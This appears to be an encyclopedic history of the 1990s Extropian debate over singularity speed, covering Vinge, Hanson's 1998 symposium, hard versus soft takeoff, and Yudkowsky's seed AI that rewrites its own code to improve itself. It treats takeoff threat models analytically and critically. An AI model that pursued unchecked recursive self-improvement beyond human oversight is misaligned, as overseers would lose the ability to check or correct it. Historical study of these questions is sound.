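# How fast would a singularity unfold? The Extropian debate of the 1990s

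## The Extropians, Vinge's essay and the 1998 discussion

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology produces minds more intelligent than human ones, and those minds take over the work of making further progress. In the 1990s, a circle of futurists who called themselves Extropians debated the idea on their Internet mailing list. They argued more about how fast change would follow than about whether such minds were possible. Some expected a different world within hours or months of the first superhuman machine, while others expected people to live through an acceleration lasting years or decades.

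The Extropians grew out of the magazine *Extropy*. The philosopher Max More and his friend T. O. Morrow published fifty copies of its first issue in 1988. A mailing list followed in 1991, a first conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. *The Extropian Creed* (2000), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, gives these dates and describes the group's outlook as libertarian transhumanism, which favored developing every kind of technology as fast as possible, with little or no government. Belief in a singularity was common on the list, but members didn't have to share it. *The Extropian Principles* (More 1996), the group's statement of its philosophy, attributes the expectation of a singularity only to "some of us".

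### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

The core idea was thirty years old by then. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. But his argument doesn't establish how fast the explosion would unfold, since it holds equally well whether each round of redesign takes an afternoon or a decade.

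Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, took up the idea in a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, interfaces might become so intimate that users count as superhumanly intelligent, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend on computer hardware, and Vinge based his forecast on its steady improvement, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

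Vinge called the event the Singularity because old models of the world would stop working at that point. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had earlier recalled John von Neumann speaking of an approaching singularity in human affairs, though von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. For Vinge the essential feature was superhuman intelligence, and his definition doesn't require any quantity to become infinite.

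Vinge also distinguished two grades of superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. His example thinks a million times faster than its keepers, so it does about 19,000 years of thinking in one week of their time. A strongly superhuman mind differs in kind as well as speed. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He believed that thinking about the strong kind would produce the best guesses about the world after the Singularity.

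Vinge wrote that the runaway would probably happen faster than any earlier technical revolution, since superhuman minds would be driving it. The trigger might surprise even the researchers, who would think they were only adjusting some parameters. In the passage that his critics and supporters quoted most eagerly, he asked what happens "a month or two (or a day or two) after that". He replied that he had only analogies to offer, chiefly the rise of humankind, and that "we will be in the Posthuman era". He was predicting how soon a new age would begin, and he did not describe what anyone would have built, bought or moved in those weeks. Elsewhere in the essay he gave a looser time scale, writing that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would likely happen "in the next century".

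Vinge expected the software to be harder than the hardware, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. The first program of human ability would then have computing power to spare, which makes a quick climb more likely. But he also thought that intelligence amplification, his name for improving people through networks and interfaces, was probably an easier route to superhumanity than a pure AI project, and that it was already under way without most of its developers noticing. A sudden awakening is harder to picture if superhumanity arrives that way.

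Vinge also considered that the singularity might not happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work, and the world would enjoy a golden age that was also "an end of progress". Several of his critics in 1998 defended an outcome between Vinge's two, in which progress keeps accelerating but neither runs away nor levels off.

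### Four questions in one

"How fast?" can ask for four different things, and people on the list often slid from one to another.

| Question | Form of an answer | Vinge in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| When does superhuman intelligence arrive? | A calendar year | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| How long does the step from human level to far beyond it take? | Hours, years or decades | More intelligent beings "shortly thereafter" |
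| How long does the world then take to change? | Days, years or decades | A posthuman era within a month or two |
| How fast does total output grow? | Percent a year, or a doubling time | No figure |

The answers can vary independently. One person may expect superhuman machines only in 2100 but believe that everything will change within a week of their arrival. Another may expect them in ten years, followed by decades of adjustment. A program could also go from human level to far beyond it in a day without changing harvests, buildings or laws for years.

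Technology can also advance faster than economic output. In a discussion of timing on the list (Finney and Hanson 1998), the programmer Hal Finney imagined laboratories producing new ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Some people would push forward while others held back, and he called this strain "social shear". Economic growth might then be a poor measure of progress. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) preferred the economic measure. He used "explosive growth" to mean sudden, very rapid growth of the world economy, which people can at least measure.

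Later writers use *hard takeoff* for a transition from roughly human-level to far superhuman intelligence that takes hours to months, too fast for society to respond. They use *soft takeoff* for the same transition spread over years, decades or longer. Neither term specifies when the transition begins.

### Three shapes of growth

Much of the argument turned on curves, and the participants had three in mind.

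Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays the same. If output starts at 100 and doubles every ten years, it reaches 200 after ten years, 400 after twenty and 800 after thirty. The yearly additions keep growing, but the growth rate stays at about 7 percent, and output never reaches infinity.

Suppose instead that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Output goes from 100 to 200 in ten years, to 400 in another five, and to 800 in another two and a half. The intervals 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … add up to 20, so output passes every finite number before year 20. Mathematicians call that date a singularity. No real economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the model must have failed by then.

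The two curves lie closer together than they look. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the growth of a quantity *x* as

dx/dt = x^a, with x = 1 at the start.

With a = 1, growth is proportional to size and the curve is exponential. With a = 2 the solution is x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. For values in between Moravec wrote a as (n + 1)/n and found

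x = (n/(n − t))^n,

which becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 1.1 (n = 10) therefore still leads to a singularity, ten times later than an exponent of 2. In an earlier set of equations, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he had given the exponent of 2 a meaning. If the world's knowledge raises both the power of each computer and the number of computers, total computing power grows as the square of knowledge. Moravec worked this out just after the 1998 discussion, but it bears directly on it. Everyone agreed that better tools help to make better tools. Whether growth then stays exponential or runs away depends on how strongly they help.

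The third shape is a one-time jump. An invention might suddenly raise the output of an economy growing at 3 percent a year from 100 to 150. A year later output is 154.5, so it is growing at 3 percent again, though it stays 50 percent higher than it would have been without the invention. An observer who measured growth only during the jump would report 50 percent and might mistake it for the start of an explosion.

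### Arguments about speed before 1998

The list's public archive begins in late July 1996, when More announced a move to a new server, so it does not include the exchanges of the first five years. The archived posts show that both sides already had their main arguments two years before the symposium.

Dan Clemmensen, one of the members who expected the fastest change, had drawn up a timetable that spring. In *Paths to the Singularity*, Clemmensen (1996) imagined a partnership between one or more people and software on the Internet, only modestly more inventive than the cleverest human. This entity would rewrite its software until it made the best possible use of every computer it could reach, which would take "a few hours at most". It would then buy control of suitable companies and have them make machine tools to its specifications. He estimated that planners of human ability would need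 between a few days and three weeks for that stage, and the entity perhaps only hours. He declined to guess what came next. In his account, technical progress had so far been exponential, and thresholds such as the printing press and the computer had raised its rate. The last threshold would produce others in rapid succession and make the curve "hyper-exponential", though not literally infinite. Clemmensen gave no derivation for the hours or the weeks, and the weeks depend on finding firms eager enough for business to start work at once.

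That September Hanson challenged him in a thread called *The Singularity and Nanotechnology*. They were discussing molecular nanotechnology, in which "assemblers" would build machines with atomic precision, including more assemblers. Clemmensen held that it would make local production so cheap that the existing economy would collapse before another could form. Hanson (1996) replied that all this depended on the speed of change, and asked, "Why would it be that fast?" Clemmensen (1996) asked in return what would limit the speed when nanotechnology leads to better nanotechnology.

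Hanson accepted that there would be feedback but argued that it implies "only change at some speed", because imagining, designing, testing, tuning and marketing each product takes time and intelligence. He added, from memory, that production accounted for only about 15 percent of American output. If so, free manufacturing would let the same resources yield about 18 percent more, a fairly modest one-time gain.

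Peter McCluskey, another member, saw no sign of a sudden change in the feedback and expected the first assemblers to be hard to program. Clemmensen made the good reply that the first assembler, unlike the first computer, would help fabricate the second, which at least identified something new. On the same day he reduced his case to four propositions: a nanotechnology factory can build another factory; people who have an assembler can build a factory; people know how to build the first assembler without nanotechnology; and they will develop capable design software. These are weaker than he thought, because they concern only what is possible. None includes a duration, so they don't support the "rapid feedback" in his conclusion.

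The dispute had meanwhile moved from factories to intelligence. When a member called positive feedback in intelligence unprecedented, Hanson answered that research feeding back into education was already an example. Humanity gets better at learning as it learns more, he argued, but this feedback does not cause growth as fast as the other member thought possible.

In November Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI, argued from a calculation rather than an analogy. He assumed that computer power doubles every two years. Once computers do the research, it would double every two *subjective* years, so each doubling would halve the calendar time to the next. The intervals of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years, so computer power would become infinite four years after the machine researchers reached human equivalence. Eugene Leitl (1996) disputed the premise of steady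 doubling. He wrote that memory bandwidth was hardly rising, and that computing was already in a "saturation zone" and would advance in fits and starts. He also objected that a mathematical singularity was different from the technological one.

Finney (1996) raised a better objection later that month. Engineers already used ever-faster computers to design computers, so the feedback loop was already operating, and it had produced exponential growth. Yudkowsky could have answered that the human engineers in that loop think at a constant speed, and that his series starts only when machines replace them. Finney also distinguished calendar time from time as people experience it. If everyone thinks and lives ten times as fast, progress is ten times faster by the calendar but no faster for the people living through it.

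By October 1997, Clemmensen and Yudkowsky were debating how many days a singularity would take. Yudkowsky (1997) thought a networked intelligence could develop into its final successor in considerably less than two weeks if anyone had connected a protein-synthesis machine to the Internet. According to a post by Yudkowsky in the same thread, Clemmensen claimed to be the most radical believer on the list because he had predicted in May 1996 that the singularity would occur within a decade, or by 2006. Yudkowsky also thought it could happen at any time, but explained that he meant this more as a potential than a probability.

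### The 1998 symposium

In July 1998 Bryan Moss (1998), a regular reader of the list, complained in *The Singularity* that he had heard the term "singularity" used for several incompatible scenarios. In one of them, AI sped up the creation of better computers. Moss saw no reason for this to cause a sudden change, since hardware and software already drove their own improvement.

Hanson, who had published his own theory of growth that June in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), then organised a more disciplined exchange. He explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on any topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings. They included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler, the physicist Freeman Dyson,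 the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian, and Good. None of these six took part.

Thirteen people commented: Gregory Benford, David Brin, Damien Broderick, Nick Bostrom, Alexander Chislenko, Hanson, McCluskey, More, Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Yudkowsky. Each could write up to 1,500 words, Hanson told the list on 17 August in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*. Vinge replied to the comments, and two weeks of open discussion began on 6 September. Hanson had arranged for Vinge and the commentators to receive every message with "singularity" in its subject line, though Vinge had warned that his teaching might make him slow or brief, according to Hanson's *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*.

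Much of the discussion had nothing to do with speed. The first of the fifteen posts that Hanson selected for publication, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), is titled "Are posthumans understandable?", and several of the written comments also dwelt on whether people could know anything about minds greater than their own. That question is separate from speed, because superhuman minds might become incomprehensible over several centuries, or might transform the world in a week in ways that an outsider could have predicted.

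Hanson did not get the discussion of speed he wanted from Vinge. In a post headed *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Hanson conceded that he had been wrong to build the discussion around Vinge's concept. He now thought Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that big changes will come with superhuman minds. Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon those minds would arrive and how fast change would follow, but he did not treat them as part of the concept and was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them. Defending a fast transition fell largely to Yudkowsky, whom Hanson described on 17 September as apparently the only person there willing to argue for explosive growth.

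*Extropy Online*, the web successor of the magazine, published the comments, Vinge's replies and a selection of the posts that autumn. Chislenko (1998) announced the issue on 4 November by asking whether development would reach infinite speed around 2030 or "just" outrun human comprehension, a question the discussion had left open. More and Vita-More (2013) reprinted part of the exchange in *The Transhumanist Reader*, with eight of the thirteen commentators. They left out Benford, McCluskey, Porter, Sullivan and Yudkowsky, so the book includes the leading sceptics about a sudden jump but not the commentator who argued hardest for one.

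## Vinge's fast transition and Broderick's Spike

Vinge left most of the arguing about speed to others in 1998, but his 1993 essay had given a reason to expect a fast transition. Natural selection solves problems by trying out variants in the real world. If the climate turns cold, the animals with thin coats die, and after many generations the species has thicker fur. A person can imagine the coming winter and sew a coat in a day. Vinge described this as simulating the world in one's head, and he thought it let people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argued that machines running such simulations even faster would make the future as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

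Vinge restated his argument for the symposium. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had pointed out that "the singularity" could mean very fast progress, superintelligence or unpredictability, and called the first "Verticality". Vinge replied that verticality was only a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. In the version of Vinge's argument that Hanson quoted to the list, evolution was the first simulation and ran at the speed of the world itself. Human thought then made adaptation several orders of magnitude faster, and computers were about to outpace the brain's biological "hardware". Vinge also imagined one or two phases beyond that, which he called "a frail and indefensible conjecture".

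The analogy makes a speedup plausible but doesn't establish its size. If people would need a century to bring about some great change unaided, a thousandfold speedup would cut that to about five weeks, and a tenfold speedup to ten years. The first is a hard takeoff and the second a soft one, and Vinge's reasoning is compatible with both.

Vinge was most interested in strong superhumanity, meaning minds of a different kind from ours, and faster simulation alone would not produce them. In September, when the discussion turned to uploads, which are human minds copied from brains and run on computers, he wrote in a message that Hanson forwarded that raising only their clock rate would result in weak superhumanity. The uploads would still seem superhuman to outsiders, but they "would not become much greater within themselves".

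In talks and interviews he treated that step as short. In *Singular Visionary*, a *Wired* interview, he told Kelly (1995) that once people had made machines as smart as themselves, it was a small leap to imagine smarter ones soon afterwards. That February he had asked an audience of computing professionals in San Diego what they would build five months after the first human-level machine, and what it would build five months after that. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, reports the talk, including Vinge's suggestion that people might look west some time later and notice a mountain range they didn't remember. Vinge used the five months as an illustration and did not derive the figure from anything.

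### Hard takeoff, soft takeoff or neither

In a message of 15 September 1998, which Hanson forwarded to the list a day later, Vinge sorted the possible futures into three groups: a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and a "null" case, in which the singularity doesn't happen or nobody can recognise it. He gave no durations, but he said which mechanisms he thought likely to be fast. He also ranked the outcomes as he would bet on them that morning, adding that betting was "really foolish now".

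| Outcome | Speed Vinge expected | Place in his ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence through fine-grained distributed systems | Very hard takeoff | First |
| Failure to manage software complexity | No singularity | Second |
| Intelligence amplification | Perhaps slow to develop, then possibly explosive | Tied for third |
| "Metaman" | Probably a very gentle takeoff | Tied for third |
| AI, as listed in the 1993 essay | High possibility of a hard takeoff | Not among the first four |

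Fine-grained distributed systems are networks of very many small processors, such as the chips in everyday objects, that work together without a central machine. In 1993 Vinge imagined that with enough of them it might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". He didn't explain in 1998 why this route would be the fastest. One plausible reason is that the hardware would already be in place, so nobody would have to build anything once the right organisation emerged.

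Gregory Stock's book *Metaman* describes humanity and its machines as parts of one global superorganism. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference thought this version of the singularity had happened centuries ago. Damien Sullivan took up the idea on the list, arguing that large firms already make things no single person can understand, so in that sense the singularity had happened or was under way. A takeoff that gradual is hard to distinguish from ordinary history.

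Vinge ranked a "very hard takeoff" as the most likely outcome but attached no probabilities to the ranking, so he could have given it a chance well below one half. The two leading outcomes are also near opposites, differing largely in whether anyone can get very large, complicated software systems to work.

### Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law

Vinge took the possibility of failure seriously enough to invent a law for it. In his reply to Max More, Vinge imagined an analyst in 2050, in a world where none of the predicted events had occurred, who had to explain why they had been impossible all along. The analyst might appeal to "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that computer hardware improves exponentially. According to the Counterpoint, the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its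 hardware:

S = k log₂ H

Here H is the effectiveness of the hardware, S that of the best software it can support, and k a constant. If hardware doubles every T years from a starting value H₀, then after t years H = H₀ · 2^(t/T), and

S = k log₂ H₀ + (k/T) t.

Software then improves linearly while hardware improves exponentially. A thousandfold gain in hardware is about ten doublings, so it adds about 10k to S, and the next thousandfold gain adds only another 10k. In that case, processors could become a million times faster without becoming nearly a million times more useful, and the argument from simulation speed would fail even though its premise about hardware was true.

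Vinge offered the law as a scenario with symptoms people could watch for, not as a claim that it holds. He called his statement of it "a bungle" because he had not defined the "effectiveness" of software in a measurable way. Repeated disasters in large computing projects would be one symptom, though a weak one, since some would also occur on the way to a singularity. He thought programming methods were a better guide. If designers continued to treat large systems as deterministic engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic methods resembling biology, he thought the singularity was likely, and that within ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. He didn't think safety concerns would rule out such systems, because people had trusted their lives to animals before.

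Vinge named other signs in his reply to Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who had written about how slowly technologies spread. One was lasting unemployment caused by technology. Another was that the most productive research groups would stop running short of scientists and engineers. He also expected old infrastructure to slow change less than it had before, because new systems would be so much better and so easy to install that owners would have to adopt them despite huge investments in the old ones. This is one of the few places where he addressed how quickly the machines' progress would spread to the rest of the world, and he offered it as an intuition.

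### A forecast he hoped was wrong

Vinge told More that he expected the transition to be "superfast", but that a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer, and I hope for one". If the takeoff was soft, people would also have time to act on their guesses about superhuman minds, so he thought those guesses would then be a matter of life and death. He mentioned a scenario by Hans Moravec in which old-style humans keep the Earth while competition is hard elsewhere.

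His worst case was a hard takeoff during an arms race. He pictured two states running military programs to build a superhuman intellect, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. Each side spies on the other with steadily better technology, and as the race comes down to its final hours, both take very big chances. Vinge wrote that this "might be a real extinction event", though he agreed with Sandberg that the use of weapons of mass destruction would probably do little to slow technical progress. The danger in his story comes from the speed as much as from the machines, since neither government has time to check what it is about to switch on. He still held this view when he told Ottinger (2011), in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, that paths leading to a very quick transition were probably dangerous and that a military arms race would be bad news.

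### Where the takeoff terms came from

The earliest documented uses of "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" come from the 1998 symposium. In his written comment, Hanson contrasts Vinge's view with a "soft take-off" lasting "about a century", and he put both phrases in quotation marks himself. Vinge then used "soft take-off" in his reply to Hanson and "hard take-off" in his reply to Sandberg, before turning the two terms into a scheme in September.

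Hanson's quotation marks suggest that he was quoting the phrase, probably from something Vinge had said earlier. Other words that Hanson quotes in the same comment come from the *Wired* interview, but Kelly and Vinge did not speak of takeoffs there. Vinge also mentions that Max and Natasha More had interviewed him the previous year. Hanson may have taken the phrase from that conversation, though no evidence confirms it. Wherever the phrase came from, Vinge was certainly the person who put the two terms side by side for the list.

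The meaning of "soft takeoff" later shifted. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) defined it as a takeoff that takes years, with a beginning and end that people might dispute. In Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?*, he said a hard takeoff would take a few months or a few hours and a soft one years or decades. A thirty-year transition would count as soft on the later definition, although it is more than three times as fast as the "soft take-off" in Hanson's comment. By 2008 the terms were common enough that a blogger, brad (2008), in *Better word than "singularity"*, proposed replacing "the Singularity" with "the Takeoff". He rejected "the spike" because a spike comes down again.

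### Broderick's Spike

The Australian writer Damien Broderick called the singularity "the Spike". He published *The Spike* in 1997 and a revised edition in 2001. Broderick (2012) described *The Spike* as the first book-length treatment of the subject, but traced the general idea of accelerating change back to magazine articles by G. Harry Stine in 1961 and Robert Heinlein in 1952. Heinlein printed a graph of a "curve of human achievement" with four possible continuations.

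The name refers to the shape of such a graph, because an exponential curve drawn over a long enough period seems to lie flat and then shoot upward. The sharp turn is partly an effect of the drawing, since changing the scale of the vertical axis moves it to a different year. In October 1997 Finney remarked that for him the singularity always stayed twenty to thirty years in the future, and Broderick replied with a passage from the book. The following spring, Broderick wrote that the Spike would recede, like any horizon, as people approached it.

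In his symposium comment, Broderick denied that the surge would arrive within the next decade. He said the curve would steepen only later, and cited expectations of about 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020. In May 1998, when two members of the list used his word "Spike" to mean something else, he had already addressed how long the surge would last.

Dan Clemmensen was then contrasting a "spike" with a "swell". In his spike, one person or at most a few would use a computer to set off a transition lasting days or weeks. In the swell, which he attributed to Sandberg, much of the research community would take part over perhaps a decade. Clemmensen thought the two views differed on what would happen once someone found a way to boost intelligence. Believers in the spike assumed that the first boost would be large enough for its owner to find the next one quickly. Believers in the swell expected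 each advance to solve only part of the problem, so other specialists would have to learn of it and apply it in their own fields. He conceded that history favoured the swell, because movable type and the computer had both extended human intelligence without setting off a spike. He argued, correctly, that a spike can happen only once, so its absence from the past proves little, but this still leaves no historical evidence for a spike.

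Broderick (1998), in *Spike or Swell*, objected that he had meant "spike" only as a memorable synonym for Vinge's singularity. His main postulate was that exponential change produces a horizon beyond which nobody can usefully speculate. He did not think the rupture would come "literally overnight, or even within a year", though he added that nobody could know in advance. Sandberg answered that the list's usage worked well in its context and might be older than Broderick's book. He wrote that the list was debating speed and self-reinforcing improvement, which had nothing to do with prediction horizons. Clemmensen could therefore use "spike" for a transition of days, while Broderick, who had made the word his book's title, used it for one of more than a year.

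Broderick's case for a steepening curve rested on computing. He accepted that "every curve saturates" but thought new technologies would plausibly take over as old ones reached their limits. Moravec had assured him that engineers tend to be pessimistic because they see every problem with current methods and have little time for the alternatives in research laboratories. Personal computers, Moravec reported, had gone from 10 million instructions per second in 1993 to 30 million in 1995 and over 100 million in 1997. That is a doubling about every fourteen months, only slightly faster in the last two years than in the first two. The figures support rapid exponential growth better than the "even swifter acceleration" that Broderick drew from Moravec's analysis of computing power per dollar.

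The 2001 edition has a similar weakness. Broderick used the largest known prime number as an index of computing power. The record stood at 909,525 digits in January 1998 and passed two million in June 1999. Drawing on an analysis by Greg Jones, an aerospace engineer, he wrote that the number itself had in effect doubled every eleven seconds in between. But the work of finding a prime depends on how many digits it has, and the digit count had taken about a year and a half to double. He also noted that the records since 1951 lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot, as they would under steady exponential growth. He acknowledged the uncertainty, giving the predicted climb to superhuman intellects a provisional 5 on a ten-point scale of "bogosity", his measure of wishful thinking.

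He did accept one of Clemmensen's arguments, that if technology advances exponentially or faster, most of the change needed for a singularity will occur in the final year, so nobody can sensibly date the event a decade ahead. The last year contributes half of the total if progress doubles every year, but only about 29 percent if it doubles every two years, in which case an observer would see most of the change coming. The surprise Clemmensen described therefore requires growth that is already extremely fast.

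### Hanson and Finney on timing

On 7 September, the second day of the open discussion, Hanson tried to resolve the matter in a post titled *Clarifying Timing Claims*. He observed that most thoughtful people would accept superhuman machines and an unimaginable world as possible outcomes of another billion years of progress. Vinge's claim was radical because he expected the machines within decades and the transformation within a few years after that. Hanson read the simulation argument as a general rule that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and he asked others whether they read it the same way.

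He saw two problems with the rule, assuming that world output is a fair measure of progress. Progress had become far faster over the hundred thousand years that ended about a century ago, even though the processors responsible, human brains, had not changed speed. Over the last century, computers had become enormously faster, but the rate of progress had hardly risen. Faster processors had therefore been neither necessary nor sufficient for faster growth. He added that even someone who accepted the rule would need to know how strongly progress responds to processor speed before drawing conclusions about timing.

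Finney (1998) replied the same evening that Vinge probably had no such simple relationship in mind. Computer simulations could be larger and more detailed than anything in a human head, as well as faster. He pointed to Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine, which could examine billions of positions without error. He thought the effect probably had a threshold, so primitive tools would make little difference and better ones a large one. Finney answered the first objection by saying that many things influence progress, and that powerful computers might still matter even though other causes had operated before. He answered the second by saying that the world's computers might have been too weak so far.

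He made the last point more precise by comparing the total power of all computers with that of all human brains. If computing power kept growing, it would exceed human brainpower within a few decades. Some invented numbers show why this would look like a threshold. Suppose computers start with a thousandth of humanity's brainpower and double in power every two years, while human brainpower stays constant.

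| Year | Computer power relative to brainpower | Yearly growth of the two combined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 0.03 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 1 | 21% |
| 30 | 33 | 40% |

The computers improve at the same rate throughout, but for the first ten years hardly anyone would notice their effect on the total. Finney thus had a good answer to Hanson's second objection, though, as he said, it depends on computers receiving problem-solving methods comparable to those people use. Under Murphy's Counterpoint they would not receive them, and the column for computer power would greatly overstate what the machines could do.

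Hanson replied three hours later that total computing power might be a plausible way to think about growth, though he wasn't sure it was Vinge's. But if computing kept growing at its present rate even after it dominated the economy, the economy would double perhaps every two years, and he doubted this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Growth in the table levels off just above 41 percent a year for the same reason. An economy that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty years, which is extraordinary by historical standards but too slow to transform the world in a month.

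The two-year figure depends on computing keeping its old doubling time after machines take over the research. Yudkowsky assumes the opposite in his series of shrinking intervals. Finney's comparison can't settle which assumption is right, because it concerns the amount of computing power and not who is improving it.

Finney had also suggested that "social shear" might make economic growth the wrong measure. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could carry out, and that the rate at which society absorbed change had long limited growth. If he was right, a surge in new ideas would add to the backlog without speeding up growth much.

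### "Uncle"

Vinge joined neither side of this exchange. On 11 September Hanson complained that many people foresaw big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. He said he was holding back his own reply to Bostrom's argument from nanotechnology and uploads because Vinge had disavowed that argument. Vinge then sent the message with the three-part scheme, in which he denied having written off the upload scenario. Hanson forwarded it and about half an hour later posted his surrender, which begins "O.K. Uncle". He complained that Vinge would not defend his views on speed, and compared him with Eric Drexler, who had expressed dramatic opinions in private about the timing of nanotechnology but, as far as Hanson knew, had not defended them in public. In a related thread, where Hanson had asked for published analyses of explosive growth, another member replied that Drexler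 would surely be interested in a debate, although it might be hard to find a forum he would accept.

The complaint is too harsh in one respect, because Vinge had elaborated on his views. He had given a reason for expecting speed, described how he might be wrong, listed signs that would help people tell whether he was, and, in the message Hanson had just forwarded, ranked the outcomes. He had also presented most of this as conjecture and had never made speed part of his definition, so Hanson was asking him to defend a thesis that he held less firmly than his readers did. But the essay's talk of months and days had encouraged those readers to expect a fast transition.

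Hanson was right about Vinge's defence of a fast transition. When More questioned the speed of the transition, Vinge referred him to the analogy he had offered Bostrom. Hanson raised two specific objections to that analogy. Vinge had almost two weeks to answer them, and Finney's replies showed that answers were available. Vinge's teaching may have left him little time, but he did write to the list again. In his last message, on 19 September, he explained why he preferred the word "singularity" to "horizon", and he did not return to the question of speed.

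## Yudkowsky's case for a sudden jump by self-improving AI

Vinge's reluctance to defend a fast transition did not trouble Eliezer Yudkowsky, because he thought Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to analyse. He told Hanson this on 11 September 1998, adding that people could either argue about how one particular AI would develop or trade analogies, and that analogies would never settle anything. He listed six factual questions that the debate depended on, from the future of computer hardware to society's reaction. His own case concerned one of them, the path that a self-improving program would follow.

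Yudkowsky (1998) had already announced a 210-kilobyte design document on 7 September, in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, and said it was about half finished. It grew out of a reply to Max More, who doubted that AI of human ability would lead quickly to anything far beyond it. Yudkowsky tried to list every property of a program that would affect whether this happened, and realised that the list needed its own page. Yudkowsky (1998) then applied the design to the symposium's questions in a second document, *Singularity Analysis*, subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses".

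The design was for a *seed AI*, a program that may start well below human intelligence and improves itself by rewriting its own code. LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits Yudkowsky with the term. His announcement of a new version of the design, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, defined a seed AI as a program that can understand its source code as well as rewrite it. His argument depends on the program's understanding of its code. An ordinary optimising compiler, which turns source code into efficient machine code, can compile its own source and become faster. But the faster compiler still produces the same code as before, so running it on itself again gains nothing.

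### A slow stage and a fast one

In his symposium comment, Yudkowsky divided the singularity into two stages. The first, the *Horizon*, begins when a mind smarter than a human, perhaps in only one specialty, first starts to affect history. Progress accelerates as better minds develop better technology, which in turn produces better minds. Societies come under strain and face the threat of a war fought with nanotechnology, which he considered worse than nuclear annihilation. He thought this stage could last a generation.

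The *Transcend* begins when the cycle of self-improvement runs entirely in software. Yudkowsky expected that the enhanced minds of the Horizon would usually need less than a year to write a seed AI, which could be far less intelligent than a person. Once its improvements lead to further improvements without stopping, he wrote, the whole process "can take a fraction of a second".

To people living through it, a generation of Horizon would look much like the gradual acceleration that Yudkowsky's opponents expected, but he disagreed with them about how it would end. He also thought the world could skip most of it, since ordinary human programmers might write the seed AI themselves. He preferred that route because it avoided the dangerous years in between. His figure of a fraction of a second covers only what software can do and leaves out any time needed to build things, and he gave no calculation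 for it.

### Human level plus the machine's advantages

More accepted that AI would reach human level but asked why it should go much further soon afterwards. Yudkowsky thought this was the best objection anyone had raised. He posted his answer to the list on the second evening of the open discussion, in a message titled *Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998).

Yudkowsky began with the idea of human-level AI. A program with all human abilities would also keep the speed and accuracy of a computer, a combination he called "the AI Advantage". As an example, he imagined Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, joined to the chess computer Deep Blue, a pairing that could play in a way neither could alone. When this combined player wondered how to get a queen to a certain square, the machine part would examine a million moves in a fraction of a second. With closer integration, the dozen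 positions the player consciously considered would already be the most plausible ones five moves ahead.

Yudkowsky expected the same effect in programming. People have a visual cortex, so they can rotate a shape in their heads without calculating the position of each point. They have nothing comparable for computer code and must work through it line by line. He proposed giving the AI a "codic cortex" that would perceive code as directly as people perceive shapes. The AI could then watch large stretches of its own program run and find errors very easily. An AI that had reached human level would therefore be a much better programmer than the people who wrote it, and it could work on its own program.

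This answers one part of More's case well. More had pointed out that human cognitive scientists have human-level intelligence but had not made themselves smarter. They can't read or edit their own brains, whereas a seed AI could read and edit its own code. But fluency in code is only part of what the AI would need. Yudkowsky (2000) later wrote in *What is a codic cortex?* that the codic cortex notices features of code, as the visual cortex notices edges, but does not translate goals into designs. Some other part of the program therefore has to work out what a better mind would look like. The chess example leaves out this difficulty. A chess program can check millions of moves because the rules are exact and the game soon shows which moves were good, but nobody has an equally quick test of whether a new design for a mind is an improvement.

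### Bottlenecks and snaps

Yudkowsky described the path of a seed AI using three quantities. *Power* is the raw computing capacity of the hardware, *intelligence* is what the program can do, and *efficiency* is how much intelligence it gets out of a given amount of power. Power stays roughly fixed at first, because the program can't make itself new chips. A more intelligent program can optimise its code better, which raises its efficiency and so makes it more intelligent again.

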